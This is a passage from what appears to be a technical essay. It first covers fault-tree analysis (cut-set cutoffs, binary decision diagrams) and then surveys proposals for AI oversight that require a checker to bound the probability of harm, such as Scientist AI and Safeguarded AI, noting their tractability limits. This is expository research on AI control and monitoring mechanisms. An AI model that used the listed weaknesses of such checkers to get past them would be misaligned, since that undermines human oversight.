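The number of minimal cut sets can grow quickly. A single voting gate that fails when any 10 of its 20 inputs fail has 184,756 of them. RiskSpectrum therefore discards sets whose probability is below a cutoff, and according to the 2020 paper, an appropriate cutoff keeps the effect within acceptable limits. But the sum over the remaining sets is then no longer a proven upper bound. A million discarded sets with probabilities just below 10^−12 could add almost 10^−6 to the risk. For a sound bound, the program would also have to add an upper bound on the total probability of the discarded sets.

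Binary decision diagrams avoid both the overestimate from the union bound and the omissions from the cutoff. For the cooling system, the diagram first tests B. If B hasn't happened, the system works. Otherwise the diagram tests A, and then C if A hasn't happened, so the exact risk is 0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.000199. The diagram for a large fault tree may be too big to build, in which case analysts can use diagrams for separate parts of the tree and bounds for the rest.

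### What proposals for overseeing AI ask a checker to compute

Several proposals for overseeing AI systems rely on a bound on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier to prove such a bound relative to a model of the world. They rank guarantees from 0 to 10, with a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at level 9, and write that strong guarantees currently impose "a very high burden" even for fairly simple properties of software. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the highest probability of harm under any sufficiently plausible theory of the world, rather than assuming a known model. They list as open problems how to estimate the plausibility of theories efficiently, how to find the most cautious one, and how to allow for errors in the estimates. They add that a full theory will generally be too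 large for the calculation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would block an action if its estimated probability of leading to harm exceeds a threshold. In the version by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. They acknowledge that exact Bayesian inference is typically intractable, and their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computation, so they rely on safety margins and on withholding answers when uncertainty is large. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's thesis for a British government research programme, includes upper bounds on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing, among the specifications to verify. She writes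 that finding a closed-form proof for a complex system "may not be tractable", and favours having AI systems search for certificates, which are far easier to check than to find.
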